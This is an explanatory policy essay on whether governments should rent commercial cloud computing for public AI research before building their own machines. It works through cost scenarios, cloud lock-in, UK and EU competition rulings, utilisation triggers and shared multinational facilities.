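A government that cannot wait years for its own machines can rent computing now and build later. Advocates of this staged strategy would start with a commercial cloud, measure how much computing people use, and then move the steady workload to owned machines. The strategy fails if leaving the cloud proves too expensive, or if the government builds capacity that too few people use.

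### The American plan

Stanford HAI's *Building National AI Research Resource* (2021) recommended buying cloud time for researchers straight away by expanding CloudBank, an NSF portal to several commercial clouds. Meanwhile, the government would test a publicly owned machine on a small scale before deciding how much to own in the long run. A large machine would take about two years to build, plus the time to choose a contractor, and nobody had shown that researchers would find it as easy to use as a commercial cloud.

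The argument against renting permanently was cost. Stanford HAI compared Amazon's prices, after a 10 percent discount that one university had negotiated, with the cost of the Summit supercomputer over five years. Amazon cost 7.5 times as much if the machines were in constant use and 2.8 times as much if use fluctuated dramatically. These ratios are based on old chips and prices, but the gap between them shows why it helps to know the pattern of demand before building.

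The task force that designed NAIRR also wanted a mix of public machines and commercial clouds. Under its *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023), the first funding round would buy about a third of the planned capacity, and further rounds would follow every two years in response to demand. Once the system was complete, each round would replace about a third of it while the rest kept running.

The planned capacity was 140 to 180 million hours a year on four-chip servers, the equivalent of 64,000 to 82,000 chips running continuously. The pilot had only about 2,300 recent federal chips in January 2026, so the building stage has hardly begun.

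The task force let the results of each funding round determine the balance between public and commercial machines. Russell Wald of Stanford HAI wanted a clearer statement that the public share should grow. He had a point, because a programme with no target for owned capacity can keep renting indefinitely without anyone deciding to.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government needs 10,000 chips and expects to use them 80 percent of the time. It can rent each chip for $3 an hour or own it for $14,000 a year, as in the earlier ownership example. Renting costs $210 million a year and owning costs $140 million, but a data centre takes two years to build. Over six years, renting throughout costs about $1.26 billion, while renting for two years and then owning costs about $0.98 billion.

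If use reaches only 40 percent, the yearly rent falls to $105 million, while owning still costs $140 million. The rent falls only if the government pays by the hour rather than for reserved chips.

The government doesn't have to decide everything on the first day. These are the six-year costs of four plans:

| Plan | At 80 percent use | At 40 percent use |
|---|---|---|
| Rent throughout | $1.26 billion | $0.63 billion |
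| Start building now, and own all 10,000 chips from year three | $0.98 billion | $0.77 billion |
| Rent for two years, then build for all 10,000 only if use is high | $1.12 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Own 5,000 from year three, and add 5,000 in year five only if use is high | $1.05 billion | $0.49 billion |

Compared with building everything now, waiting two years to decide costs $140 million more if use is high and $140 million less if it is low. Waiting is therefore the better of these two plans if low use is more likely than not.

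Building in two halves is better still unless the government is very sure of its demand. Using 5,000 chips 80 percent of the time does the same work as using 10,000 chips 40 percent of the time, so the first 5,000 are worth owning in either case, and waiting has value only for the other half. On these figures, building everything at once is cheapest only if the chance of low use is below 20 percent. This assumes the work can be spread fairly evenly over the year. If it comes in bursts, fewer chips are worth owning.

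A government can also shorten the wait by obtaining land, permits and a grid connection early. It should buy the chips last, because they cost the most and lose value quickly. In the two-step plan, opening the second half one year sooner would save $35 million if use were high. If the chance of high use is 50%, preparing early is worth up to about $17 million.

The rental price matters as much as demand. If it fell to $2 an hour before the machines were running, owning them would save nothing, even at 80 percent use.

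### Why renters stay

Moving to owned machines saves $70 million a year in this example, or $280 million over the four years. The plan fails because of lock-in if leaving the cloud costs more than $280 million, or if nobody has the money or authority to leave.

*Transfer fees* get the most attention but are probably the smallest obstacle. At the nine cents a gigabyte used earlier, moving ten petabytes out of a cloud incurs a one-time fee of $900,000. The fees matter more if the government keeps its data in the cloud and computes elsewhere, because it pays again each time it moves the data.

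*Spending commitments* can cost far more. Cloud companies offer committed-use contracts as well as on-demand and reserved prices, according to Sochat and Milroy. If the government has promised to spend $210 million a year and the contract has a year left when its own machines open, the government pays for both the contract and the machines. The $210 million alone uses up three-quarters of the expected saving.

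Some work is much harder to move to another cloud because of the software it uses. Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, points out that much of the software behind AI is open source, including PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for training models (Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*). A training program written with PyTorch can move between clouds with Nvidia chips fairly easily. Login systems, databases and ready-made AI services are harder to replace because each cloud company has its own.

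A country that rents can also get stuck by relying on chips that cloud companies design for their own use. Stanford HAI counted access to these chips as an advantage of renting, but a government may be unable to buy them later and would then have to adapt its software to different chips.

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle to government-run AI computing, in a critique of a Vanderbilt University proposal for the US government to build its own AI systems, from chips to applications. Skilled people can earn more in industry, and he argues that higher pay would not be enough without a clear mission and a culture that supports the best performers. A long period of renting makes the problem worse, since staff learn one company's tools and nobody learns to run a data centre. But Lockwood acknowledges that the Department of Energy and NSF have provided supercomputers for decades, largely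 through contractors and universities. A country can therefore own its machines without hiring every engineer as a civil servant.

Budgets may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. At $40,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $400 million. If the government buys them in a year when it is still paying $210 million in rent, its spending on computing nearly triples before it saves anything. Renewing a rental contract is also routine, while a new machine needs a political decision that the next government can reverse, as Britain's did in 2024.

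A country can also get stuck with a cloud sold as sovereign. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, compares leaving one to switching cable companies, except that the country's entire AI infrastructure may be running on that cloud.

### What the competition authorities found

Stanford HAI assumed in 2021 that the cloud market was highly competitive and that the government could change providers whenever a contract ended. British and European regulators have since found that changing providers is much harder than that.

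Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud market was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). It then planned to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft had "strategic market status", a legal label that would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from both companies instead.

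| Case | Measure | Latest status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Voluntary commitments | Fees for switching dropped, other barriers remain | CMA update in spring 2027 |
| UK: Microsoft's business software | Proposed strategic market status | Consultation closed | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| EU: Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act | Companies designated in late 2026 | Six months to comply |

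By the CMA's first progress check in October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for customers who move data to another provider and had begun linking their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google's (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*). Next, the regulator wants simpler management of logins across several clouds and fewer obstacles to moving whole systems between providers. The remaining barriers also affect customers who use several clouds at once, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The CMA has not ruled out a full investigation.

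The Computer Weekly opinion article *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues that only enforceable commitments will work, because large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions. The record so far partly supports this. The companies dropped a fee within six months without being ordered to, but that fee was the barrier that cost them least to remove.

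The CMA's second case concerns the price of leaving Microsoft's cloud. It covers Windows, Office, databases and other business software, and the CMA wants to examine early on how Microsoft licenses this software to rival cloud companies. If a ministry pays more to run Microsoft's software on a competitor's cloud, it has a reason to stay with Microsoft even when the competitor's computers are cheaper. The Open Cloud Coalition puts the cost to the British public sector at £60 million a year (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). That would pay for another Isambard-AI about every four years. The coalition's members include Google, which would gain from the restrictions the coalition wants. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open and work with others. The CMA is now considering responses to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

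The European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers in cloud computing, which subjects them to the EU's strictest competition rules for digital markets. It named proprietary technical features as one reason customers find it hard to switch providers (Woollacott (2026), in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*). The companies have six months to comply, until around June 2027, so the effect on customers is still unknown.

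These measures mostly help customers who move from one cloud company to another. A direct link between Amazon and Google is of little use to a ministry that wants to move its work into its own data centre, and a waiver for customers who switch providers might not cover that move. A government that plans to build should get written confirmation that it does.

### Building too early

Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI projects may leave governments with stranded or underused investments. If use in the example were only 20 percent, renting for six years would cost $315 million, while building everything at once would cost $665 million and leave most of the chips idle until they became outdated.

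Demand for free computing is hard to predict. According to Stanford HAI, Google's Kaggle website offered users 30 hours of AI chip time a week, and only 15 percent exceeded the limit. Stanford HAI also suggested that some researchers leave cloud credits unspent because they find the platforms hard to use. But in Canada, demand for the national research computers far exceeded supply, although many groups managed with the basic allocation open to every eligible researcher.

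The two cases are compatible if most users need little computing power and a minority need a great deal. A general research machine will probably be fully used, while a machine designed for training very large models may depend on a few teams for most of its use. A government should therefore identify those teams before it orders the chips. Demand also depends on user training and support staff, because people need to know how to use the machine.

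### Terms to settle before renting

A government has the most bargaining power before it signs its first large contract, so that is the time to prepare for leaving.

A country can start by making its software portable. The NAIRR Task Force wanted a standard software environment that could run on any supplier's machines, packaged in containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs. But a program that calls one company's database will still need that database, even in a container. A government can find such problems by regularly running a few important jobs with a second supplier. American researchers have a head start because they can already reach several clouds through CloudBank's portal.

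The *exit terms* should cover a move to the government's own machines as well as to another cloud. They should set the price of transferring data and require the company to hand the data over in a usable format and help with the move for a set period. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch to another provider or to their own equipment, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. Elsewhere, the contract may be the only protection. Any spending commitment should shrink as the government's own machines come into use.

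*Reserved capacity* protects the government while it builds. If construction runs late and the rental contract has ended, the government may have to find chips during a shortage. To avoid this, the contract could let it extend the reservation month by month at a fixed price. In the example, each month of overlap, when the government pays for all the rented chips as well as its own, costs $17.5 million, so it should release the rented chips in batches as the new machines pass their tests.

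Published usage data would show whether the second stage makes sense. The most useful figures are chip-hours used, idle time, waiting time and how much work no other supplier could take over. Publishing them also makes it harder for a cloud company, or an agency that wants a new supercomputer, to exaggerate demand.

The government could then set a *utilisation trigger*, a rule agreed in advance for when to build. For example, it might order 5,000 chips once users have kept that many rented chips busy at least 65 percent of the time for a year and the site has power. Owning breaks even at 53 percent use in the example, so the higher threshold allows the rent to fall to about $2.46 an hour before owning costs more than renting.

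An agency could meet such a target by filling the chips with unimportant jobs. To prevent this, the government could count only work that has passed a review or that users partly pay for. It should also look at queues, since a shortage of rented chips can keep recorded use low even when demand is high.

The trigger will have no effect unless there is money to act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends long-term targets and funding, with flexibility about how to deliver them. A parliament could approve the whole sum at the start and release the money for chips only when the trigger is met. A later government could still cancel the plan, but it would have to do so openly instead of letting the rental contract renew.

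### Countries too small to build alone

Some countries will never have enough steady work to keep a large cluster busy. For them, the "managed interdependence" that Tanner and colleagues recommend could mean renting ordinary research computing from the cheapest foreign cloud, while keeping tax and health systems ready to run with a second supplier in another jurisdiction. This costs little and can start at once. However, two American suppliers may follow the same American order, so governments have to consider nationality when they choose the second supplier.

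Countries can also buy together. The Dais' *Can Canada Compute?* (2024) listed three options for Canada: federal buying from cloud companies, joint purchasing with trade partners, and a domestic supercomputer. A group of governments can promise a cloud company more business than any one of them, and can ask for better exit terms as well as lower prices, though they would still be renting.

*Shared facilities* can make ownership worthwhile for countries that should otherwise rent. Suppose ten countries each own 500 chips and use them 45 percent of the time. At $14,000 a year per chip, each hour of use costs $3.55, more than the $3 rent. If they put all 5,000 chips in one place and their busy periods differ enough to raise use to 70 percent, the cost falls to $2.28. One shared facility would also need fewer administrators than ten separate ones.

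Europe has shown that countries can share supercomputers for research. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and its member states, has bought machines in Finland, Italy and Germany under shared access rules. Its plans for much larger AI gigafactories have moved slowly. The country that hosts a shared machine could also favour its own users in a crisis. A treaty can guarantee each member a share, but it would be hard to enforce when chips were scarce.

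*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes *coordinated specialisation*, in which each member of a coalition contributes what it does best. The EU would bring regulation and ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan its fabs, South Korea memory, Japan rules for sharing data across borders, and India digital public services. The members would also jointly own enough computing capacity to keep critical work going if an American or Chinese supplier withdrew. This reserve would be a temporary backup, which García-Herrero and Dutta compare to a spare wheel.

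García-Herrero and Dutta model their coalition on Airbus, for which European countries built different parts of the same aircraft. They acknowledge that Airbus was unusually successful and that joint industrial projects have a mixed record. A member that had built up enough computing of its own might stop sharing it while still benefiting from the coalition's bargaining power. To reduce that risk, they want members to agree on rules for access, audits and disputes before building anything.

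Another weakness of the proposal is that the coalition would depend on Taiwan for its fabs, so a blockade would cut off its main source of new chips. It might cope well with an American export ban on models, since the shared computers could run open-weight ones. Specialisation also takes many years to organise, so a small country that needs computing soon would do better to join a common purchase or an existing shared facility and ask for a guaranteed number of chip-hours in return for its contribution.
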